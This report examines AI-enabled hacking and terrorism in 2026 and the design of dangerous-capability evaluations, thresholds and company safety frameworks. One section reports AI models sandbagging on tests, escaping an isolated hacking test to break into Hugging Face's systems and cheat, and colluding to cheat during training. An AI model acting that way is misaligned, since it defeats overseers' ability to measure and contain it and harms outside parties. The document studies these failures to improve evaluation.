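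The same report describes a group with suspected links to China that used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. In February, Google had found criminals advertising such agents but no evidence that anyone was using them in real attacks. But even in May, malicious actors most often used AI as ordinary users do, for research and solving technical problems.

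Propaganda had changed less. A pro-Russian campaign appeared to have cloned the voices of real journalists, but Google found that AI had not given influence campaigns any breakthrough capability. Google sells security services, and Hughes and colleagues caution that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major developments. Google's account is more credible because it reported no breakthrough.

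On 3 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents in the coming months. AI was helping people find software flaws much faster, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks exploiting those flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The rise had therefore begun about two months before the earlier warning. The two statements may not conflict, since the first compared attacks with the surge in newly discovered flaws. But anyone who relied on the first would have thought the increase had not yet begun.

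The NCSC attributes the rise largely to free software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, together with cheap open models and illegal resale of access to commercial ones. Security testers had built the software to find weaknesses in their clients' systems. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC judged that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. However, attackers could search for weaknesses faster, more thoroughly and at lower cost than before.

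The NCSC also says the agents learn instantly from their failures. This is the clearest sign in any of these records that adaptability matters in real attacks as well as in tests. The agents' activity is also conspicuous, so defenders who monitor their networks can detect it easily. The NCSC warns that later tools may be harder to detect. If they are, fewer victims will notice the attacks, and recorded cases could fall while use grows.

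### The FBI's December warning

On 5 December, the FBI warned that hackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement agencies. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI named neither the victims nor the people responsible. Earlier that week, the cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

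The FBI's warning centres on ARTEX, a free security-testing tool released in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), attackers were misusing it by August, and the FBI issued its first alert about three months later, on 13 November. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, but the tool does much of the remaining work.

A tool is hard to withdraw once people have copied it. ARTEX kept spreading after the code-sharing site GitHub stopped offering it on 8 October. A search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total is not a count of attackers.

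In September, Jason Bilnoski of the FBI's cyber division told CyberScoop, a security news site, that use of AI was growing exponentially among both states and criminals. His superior, Brett Leatherman, said that AI was giving middle-ranking criminal groups abilities like those of states, according to ThreatBeat's *AI has leveled the field between cybercriminals and nation state hackers*. The NCSC is more restrained in its annual review, where it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their aims (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

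### Do the autumn warnings overtake the forum study?

Hughes and colleagues found that AI had caused little disruption. This was a reasonable conclusion for the period they studied, but it no longer describes hacking at the end of 2026. Their main data end in December 2025, and a later extension ends on 10 July 2026, before the first known misuse of ARTEX.

Their explanation of how criminals adopt technology has held up better. They argued that cybercriminals rarely invent frontier technology and mostly adapt what companies and researchers have already made, and ARTEX is a clear example. It also resembles the more extreme future they described, because it combines many steps of an attack in one tool. However, people still direct it, and there is no evidence yet that it has reorganised the criminal economy.

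It is less clear whether beginners now benefit. Hughes and colleagues found that AI mainly helped people who already had skills, and neither the NCSC nor the FBI has published evidence about how skilled the autumn's attackers were. Leatherman's remark about middle-ranking groups is consistent with the forum study. RAND's retest of its hacking challenges suggests that a beginner could have done some of this work with the models of April 2026, but it does not show that beginners were behind the attacks.

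Part of the contrast may come from comparing different groups. The forum study leaves out states, while the FBI's alerts about ARTEX cover both criminals and state-sponsored groups. The agencies have also given no totals, so a "marked rise" could mean from ten attacks to fifty or from a thousand to two thousand. And because the agents are noisy, their attacks are more likely to be recorded than quieter ones by people.

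The warnings also contain nothing new about romance scams, fake accounts or other frauds that don't require a break-in. The forum study is still the better evidence on these, despite its age.

Models had been getting better at hacking for years, but AI-assisted hacking rose markedly after ready-made attack software and cheap, capable models were both easy to get. Other things changed during the same months, so the timing doesn't prove that the ready-made software was the deciding factor. Even so, an evaluator who tracked only models' test scores could not have known that a free tool released in July would make such hacking common by autumn.

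### Efficiency or transformation?

Terrorists may respond to new technology differently from hackers. In May 2026, the British security scholars Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin argued that generative AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but does not transform terrorism. They based their argument on affordances, the things a tool enables a particular person to do, whether or not its designers intended them.

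Glazzard and colleagues derived three considerations from two earlier lists of what attracts violent groups to a technology. Capability is what the technology can do for terrorists, availability is how easily they can get it and use it, and effect is what they achieve with it, including the impression they make on an audience. They acknowledge that nobody has validated the two lists against evidence.

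AI is readily available to terrorists because chatbots are cheap, common and easy to use. It also makes them somewhat more capable by speeding up propaganda and research. But Glazzard and colleagues point out that terrorists could already research targets online, and they find little evidence that terrorists could turn a chatbot's answers into a new kind of attack.

They are most sceptical about whether AI-generated propaganda works. People are hard to persuade, and terrorists have to compete harder for attention now that everyone can produce more material. A movement that claims religious authority may also lose credibility if followers learn that a machine wrote its message.

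Glazzard and colleagues are also cautious because of how past warnings compared with events. Politicians warned that terrorists would use weapons of mass destruction and cripple countries by attacking their computers, while attackers were turning to knives and vehicles. Glazzard and colleagues know of no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to social media, but they tend to carry out attacks with what is cheap and easy to get.

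Broekaert and Clarke likewise discuss a theory that violent extremists choose technologies that are cheap, simple and sold in shops. The Council of Europe observes that many terrorist attacks in Europe use low-tech methods, but that technology plays a key role in preparing and publicising them. The use of a simple weapon is therefore weak evidence that AI played no part in planning the attack.

Hadley replied in July 2026 that he agreed with nearly all of this reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. An open-weight model without safeguards, running on someone's own computer, is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. It is also hard to detect, because no company can read the conversations or close the account. He argues that if terrorists prefer tools like that, there is more reason to worry. He is most concerned about individuals who radicalise themselves, for whom small amounts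 of help and encouragement could add up over a long conversation.

This is a good argument that terrorists will adopt AI, but a weaker one that AI will transform what they can do. Glazzard and colleagues had already accepted that AI is easy to get, and a tool can be cheap, simple and popular without making attacks more deadly.

The model Hadley describes also involves a compromise because, as he notes, Kimi K3 is too large for an individual to run at home. A smaller model would fit on a home computer but would know less, and running a large one on someone else's servers would give their owner a chance to notice the misuse. An ordinary chatbot is the simplest choice, but it may refuse, and its maker may be watching. Would-be attackers can't yet have the best model, complete privacy and simplicity together, though this will matter less as small models improve.

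The contrast between efficiency and transformation can mislead, because greater efficiency alone can increase harm. In the autumn, hackers exploited familiar weaknesses for familiar purposes, yet attacks rose because each attempt had become faster and cheaper. Greater efficiency could also help some terrorists finish a plan before they lose their resolve or the police find them. However, it is likely to increase hacking more than terrorist attacks, because a hacker can try thousands of targets and profit from a few, while a terrorist often gets only one attempt.

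### What would settle the dispute

Glazzard and colleagues and those who think AI is transforming terrorism both expect terrorists to use AI more, so more cases on Tech Against Terrorism's list would not show which side is right. If Glazzard and colleagues are right, attackers who use AI should succeed about as often, and do about as much harm, as similar attackers who don't. If AI is transforming terrorism, people working alone should begin to complete attacks that previously required an organisation or an expert.

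Comparing plotters who use AI with those who do not would be difficult. Careful planners may be more likely both to use AI and to succeed, which would make AI look more helpful than it is. But if the police catch some plotters because of their chatbot messages, AI could appear to help plotters less than it actually helps those who keep their use private.

Records from individual investigations could reveal more. Suppose a plotter's search history shows weeks of failure to overcome one obstacle, the chat history shows a model then providing the missing help, and the plan goes ahead. Several such cases would be strong evidence against the view that AI offers only efficiency. If investigators examined many plots and found that the models had mostly repeated what the plotters had already read elsewhere, that would support Glazzard and colleagues. Investigators could test Hadley's more specific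 prediction by recording how often they find models without safeguards on suspects' computers.

Researchers could tell from attack totals alone whether AI had increased attacks only if the effect were large. If AI doubled the number of attacks in a country that averaged ten a year, they would need a little over a year of records from before the change and as much from after it to have an even chance of finding a statistically significant increase. If AI raised the number by a fifth, they would need about 21 years of records on each side. These figures assume that attacks occur independently and that nothing else changes.

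## How evaluations are designed and how their results are used

Developers and governments act on evaluations that take weeks or months, because nobody can collect 21 years of attack records before deciding whether to release a model. Evaluators make several choices before the first test, and these choices affect what developers and governments learn.

### The threat model

CSIS compares a threat model to a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to bring about, not how severe it would be. The rungs are the resources they can use to reach the gate, such as money, skill, equipment, access and accomplices. An AI model may add some of the missing rungs.

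Suppose that counterfeiting concert tickets takes design skill, a specialist printer, the right paper and a way to find buyers, and that a model can supply only the design skill. The model would enable a print shop owner who already has the other three to sell fake tickets, but not a teenager who has only a laptop. A test of how well the model designs tickets would give the same score whichever of them used it. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to name the harm, the actor and the obstacle that the model weakens. It also wants them to report which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same ability would help defenders.

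Some companies build threat models into their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two for chemical and biological weapons. One concerns people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, who might use AI to produce a known weapon. The other concerns a well-funded team that might use AI to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. A trial with beginners provides useful evidence about the first threat but almost none about the second.

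Evaluators can also miss a danger because they never thought of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that this will get harder to avoid, because models learn from a much wider range of material than any person does and may develop abilities that nobody thinks to test.

### The proxy task

Evaluators can easily choose the wrong proxy for a dangerous task. Lukošiūtė and Swanda give the example of fraudulent emails, which researchers often judge by how convincing they are. The computer scientist Cormac Herley has argued that some fraudsters deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of convincing writing therefore measures a skill those fraudsters don't want.

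A proxy may also cover only the easiest part of the work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. Active Site's trial, in which beginners had to do the laboratory work, found no significant effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check whether a proxy task can stand in for a target task. Experts describe each task with 18 numbers, for qualities such as its complexity and the knowledge and materials it needs. A formula uses these numbers to calculate how similar any two tasks are. Researchers measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and see how well the result for the proxy predicts the result for the target.

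The proposal gives two standards for a good proxy. In the main text, a proxy should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks that researchers had not used to fit the prediction (an out-of-sample *R*² above 0.25). The appendix requires only a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. In the simplest case, *R*² is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation, and a proxy would need a correlation above 0.5 to meet the main text's standard.

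Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the method with a harmless biological task and a more sensitive one. They calculate an 88% chance that the first is a valid proxy for the second, but they assumed the formula's two constants for the illustration. With the same constants, the formula would give a 68% chance of validity even to a proxy with no similarity to its target. They acknowledge that the method needs real data to be informative.

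Researchers cannot collect real data on the most dangerous tasks, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest validating proxies on safe tasks and then extending the findings to the dangerous ones. This assumes that a pattern found among safe tasks also holds for dangerous ones. That may be true when the two differ only in the material involved, but it is doubtful when the dangerous task also involves secrecy, fear of arrest or suppliers who ask questions.

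### The comparison with existing tools

An evaluator who wants to know what a model adds must decide which tools count as already available. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* compares the help a model gives novices on biological and chemical threats with the help they could get from tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. For new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a baseline in which the best available models are those from 2023.

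Measuring uplift against a baseline from a fixed date shows gradual growth that a comparison with the latest rival model, such as Reflection AI's, can hide. Suppose each of five successive models raises people's success rate by 20% relative to the previous one. Each comparison shows an increase of only 20%, but after five models the success rate is about two and a half times the starting rate (1.2⁵ = 2.49).

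A fixed date has drawbacks too. Trials can't easily recreate the internet of 2021, since search engines now give answers written by AI. A comparison with 2021 also doesn't show how much a single release would add, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to withhold a model.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) compare costs instead of success rates. They argue that AI's main danger in hacking is that it could make the expensive parts of an attack cheap, because expense has kept complex attacks out of most people's reach.

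Rodriguez and colleagues borrow their method from the measurement of inflation, in which statisticians track the price of a basket of goods that represents what households buy. Their basket contains seven typical kinds of attack, drawn from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then used incident records and experts' estimates to find the stages of each attack that require the most time, effort or skill. Evaluators would test how far a model reduces what those stages require and combine the results into a single score.

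Suppose an attack has four stages that take 5, 10, 15 and 70 hours. A model that does the first three instantly saves 30 hours, while one that only halves the time for the last stage saves 35. If passing a test meant doing a stage without help, the first model would pass three of four tests and the second might pass none, even though the second saves more time.

In the team's test, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that AI mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That model is now far out of date, but the focus on cost has proved sensible. The NCSC's account of autumn 2026 describes familiar attacks that became cheaper and more frequent.

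Like inflation statistics, the method relies on a basket based on past behaviour, which becomes inaccurate when people change what they do. Attackers will presumably switch to whatever AI has made cheapest, so Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating the basket. They also admit that cost estimates are subjective.

### Elicitation

A model's score also depends on how hard evaluators try to get a good performance from it. On one hacking benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the examples of a common software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, it exploited 71% with one attempt at each and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart use this case to argue that an evaluation can establish the minimum a model is capable of, but not the maximum.

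OpenAI accepts this in its framework and treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a minimum for what the model can do. It says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had.

In a human trial, evaluators also have to get the best performance they can from the participants. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much practice people get with the model, what extra software they may use and how much computing power the model has. If possible, researchers should vary these conditions to find out which make a dangerous result more likely.

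### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers in many fields accept 80%, which means missing one such effect in five. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least 95% for the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern.

The number of people this requires depends mainly on how often people succeed without the model and how small an uplift the trial has to detect. These are approximate figures for 95% power at the usual 5% significance level:

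| Success without the model | Success with the model | Uplift ratio | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 80 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 470 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 720 |

Active Site's trial had 76 and 77 people in its two groups, about enough to detect the fivefold uplift in the first row. Detecting the doubling in the last row would take more than nine times as many people, each spending weeks in a laboratory.

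When a trial finds no significant difference, Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to test whether the data rule out an uplift large enough to matter. Active Site's main result is compatible with any uplift ratio from 0.24 to 2.62, so it rules out a fivefold uplift on that measure but not a doubling. Whether the result is reassuring depends on how large an uplift would be dangerous, and researchers should decide that before they see the data.

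### Estimating uplift without a trial

Because large trials take months, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, which are cheap to obtain. Researchers would use the models that have already been through human trials to fit an equation of the form

*U* = *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*B*ₙ

where *U* is the uplift ratio, each *B* is the model's score on one benchmark, and each *β* is the change in uplift that goes with one more point on that benchmark. Biology and hacking would need separate equations with different benchmarks. Researchers would then run human trials only as spot checks or when the estimate passed a set limit.

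Here is an invented example with a single benchmark. Trials find an uplift ratio of 1.25 for a model that scores 50 and 1.5 for a model that scores 60. A *β* of 0.025 fits both, and the equation predicts a ratio of 2 for a new model that scores 80. The maximum score is 100, so the prediction can never exceed 2.5, and the company will never run a new trial if it has decided to do so when the prediction reaches 5.

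Fitting the equation would also take far more data than exist. The earlier evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues review provide only nine values of *U*, for several tasks. An equation with eight or nine benchmarks could match nine values almost perfectly by chance and still predict the next one badly. In Amazon's trial, similar ratings of the model's help with chemical and radiological plans went with different amounts of uplift, which suggests another difficulty. For now, the equation is better suited to deciding which models to test first than which ones are safe.

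### A threshold set before the test

A company that sets a threshold in advance, as Amazon did in its trial, will find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. OpenAI says it decides beforehand what score on its automated tests would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier of risk. A lower score can help rule out that tier, but a higher one doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as red-teaming by experts and expensive tests by outside organisations, before making an overall judgement.

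Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed its thresholds. It describes the thresholds in words, such as an ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and asks for a strong argument that the danger is under control. This avoids a numerical threshold that may soon be out of date, but two people can read the same results and disagree about whether the help is significant. Anthropic also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

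A threshold also has to leave time to act. Many companies' plans assume that a milder ability will appear before the dangerous one and serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the dangerous ability may follow before the next test, or that both may appear at once because the same improvement produced them. CSIS reports that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 between tests six months apart, so a safety margin that allows for only a doubling would run out before the second test.

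### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when dangerous models are rare. Suppose that 1 release in 20 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 releases, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 235 | 765 | 1,000 |

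Only 45 of the 235 flags, or about 19%, are correct. A company that cancelled every flagged release would withhold about four harmless models for each dangerous one. The test is still informative, because a flag raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 19%, and fewer than 1% of the models that pass are dangerous.

One remedy is to run a second test on the flagged models only. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models and 38 of the 190 harmless ones. Slightly more than half of the models flagged by both tests are then dangerous. However, the two-test process misses about ten dangerous models, compared with five for the first test alone. Independent errors are also hard to achieve, because two tests built on the same misleading proxy task will tend to misclassify the same models.

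The share of correct flags also depends on how common dangerous models are. If half of all releases were dangerous, 82% of the same test's flags would be correct. An evaluator who learned to ignore flags when most models were weak would make a serious mistake by still ignoring them a few years later if dangerous models had become common.

### From a score to a judgement of risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco Systems show how a worrying score can lead to a moderate assessment of risk. They wrote 100 technical questions that someone might ask a chatbot during a cyberattack and gave them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered about half of them correctly. A reader of these figures alone might have concluded that chatbots had become a serious threat.

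Lukošiūtė and Swanda then considered how likely attackers were to adopt chatbots for this purpose. Chatbots offered modest gains in speed and learning, but they did not greatly reduce costs, let one person attack many more targets or make attacks harder to detect. Complete beginners still could not carry out a whole attack. As for the impact, chatbots sped up known methods but did not add many new attackers. They concluded that this use of AI did not present a high risk.

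Lukošiūtė and Swanda's discussion of fraudulent emails shows why they gave so much weight to adoption. Models could write such emails well by the end of 2022, but reports to the FBI did not rise notably in 2023. An industry group that counts these attacks recorded a sudden, sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. If so, attackers had been short of web addresses rather than well-written messages. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

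The verdict covered models from 2024 and earlier. The evaluators said they would worry more if an open-weight model without safeguards became much more accurate, or if free software automated the laborious later parts of an attack. By the autumn of 2026, attackers had much more capable open-weight models and free software that automated much of an attack, so the same reasoning would now probably lead to a more worrying conclusion about hacking.

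The method has no rule for weighting the factors, so another analyst could reach a different verdict from the same scores. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that evaluators should track as many abilities as possible, because nobody can reliably predict which ones attackers will adopt. They reply that evaluators have limited resources and must set priorities. Both points are reasonable, since tracking many abilities is practical when the tests are automated, but nobody could run a large human trial for every one.

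### What weakens a result

A test becomes less useful when models get too good at it. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, OpenAI's Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of skill at exploiting software flaws. A later model might be much more capable and get the same score, so a chart of the results would show progress stopping when it most needed watching. This problem is worse for indicators, which have to show change, than for thresholds, because a test that every model passes can still confirm that a model is above a fixed level.

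A low score can mislead if the model could have done better. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and underperform, leading its developer to release it with safeguards that are too weak. Further training can bring out some hidden abilities, but only those that people can demonstrate with examples. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for loss of control and places a model that may underperform when instructed to in the lowest, so the company evidently regards this as an early and unremarkable ability. Underperforming without instructions, and without being noticed, would be much more serious.

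A high score can also be misleading. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from the isolated environment of an internal hacking test and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Their scores were no longer good evidence of the skills the test was meant to measure, although the escape was stronger evidence of hacking ability than a score could have been. CSIS also cites a timeline in which models had cheated together during training some weeks earlier, after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed the training.

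The escape has made realistic tests harder to justify. A more realistic environment gives better evidence, but it can give a model more opportunities to cause damage if it gets out. CSIS argues that tests should not perfectly reproduce real conditions, and that evaluators should report the resulting limitations along with the scores. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident while it improved isolation and monitoring, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

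Attackers may also be better than evaluators at finding a model's dangerous uses. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better at this than every likely attacker. A developer can give evaluators an advantage by providing a version of the model without safeguards and letting them train it further. Evaluators lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. A government's own specialists may also be more skilled than the evaluators. A test that finds no dangerous uses is therefore most reassuring about unskilled people using a closed model and least reassuring about a state using an open-weight one.

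### Companies' own rules

Companies were the first to connect test results with decisions about releases. Anthropic published its first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These policies provided a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

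OpenAI's Astra was the first model to reach the upper threshold, Critical. On 18 August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the model might be Critical for hacking. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it was. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, with stronger protections.

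Crossing the highest threshold did not delay the release for long after the announcement, but it changed the terms of the release. OpenAI restricted access to the most powerful hacking functions and added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also prevent some legitimate work by organisations trying to protect themselves.

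The same company builds the model, sets the threshold, decides whether the model has crossed it, and can change the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was revising its framework just as Astra approached the Critical threshold. Revising rules after a serious incident is sensible, and OpenAI accepted new monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs. Still, outsiders would have more reason to trust the outcome if someone outside the company had judged whether the new rules were stricter.

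Anthropic has changed its commitments more openly. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever competitors did. The current one separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations by itself. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. The argument has some force, but any company could use it to excuse itself, and then nobody would stop. Anthropic has also promised regular risk reports and aims to have outside experts review them. GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than leaving in place promises that the company would break, but says the overall effect depends on what Anthropic and its competitors do next.

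### Governments' rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out how to meet those duties. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly as the public summary of its safety framework under the code. The document also serves as the framework that California's law on advanced AI requires. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI.

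OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for cyberattacks and gives adapting to strong defences as an example of what a model in the highest tier could do. It therefore treats adaptability as part of a dangerous skill, not as a general ability. OpenAI has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. It regards its approach there as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. This is defensible because the effects of persuasion vary so much with the topic and the audience, but it means that no persuasion score would trigger stronger safeguards before release.

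In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 required government agencies to set up a voluntary framework by 1 August for reviewing advanced models before release. It also called for classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that developers would give the government access up to 30 days before release and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Developers that have seen this may find the voluntary review hard to refuse.

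### Is terrorism a category of its own?

Adam Hadley complained in July 2026 that nobody in government planned to test systematically how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The classified tests in the June order concern hacking. The government's testing agreements with the main developers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and Hadley objects that officials assume terrorism falls under one of these. He wants every developer to test for terrorism separately, with one measure of whether a model will help and another of how much its help adds.

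No public sign of a change had appeared by early December. None of OpenAI's four categories is terrorism, and Anthropic's thresholds for misuse by violent people concern chemical and biological weapons. However, both documents were already in force when Hadley's complaint came out, so they confirm what he described but cannot show how the companies responded. The American framework is even harder to check because officials would not disclose its contents, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Outside government, Tech Against Terrorism has continued to expand its own tests.

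The gap exists partly because companies plan for large-scale harms. The main example of severe harm in OpenAI's framework is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Most attacks with knives, vehicles or guns kill far fewer people. A knife attack also takes little skill, so a model could help with one without crossing any threshold for dangerous capability.

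A separate capability threshold for these attacks would probably add little. Hadley makes a stronger case for testing whether models are willing to help, since models in his organisation's pilot refused requests about explosives much more often than requests about planning or knives. A developer can run such tests on every new version at little cost, and can correct a weak refusal without making the model less capable.
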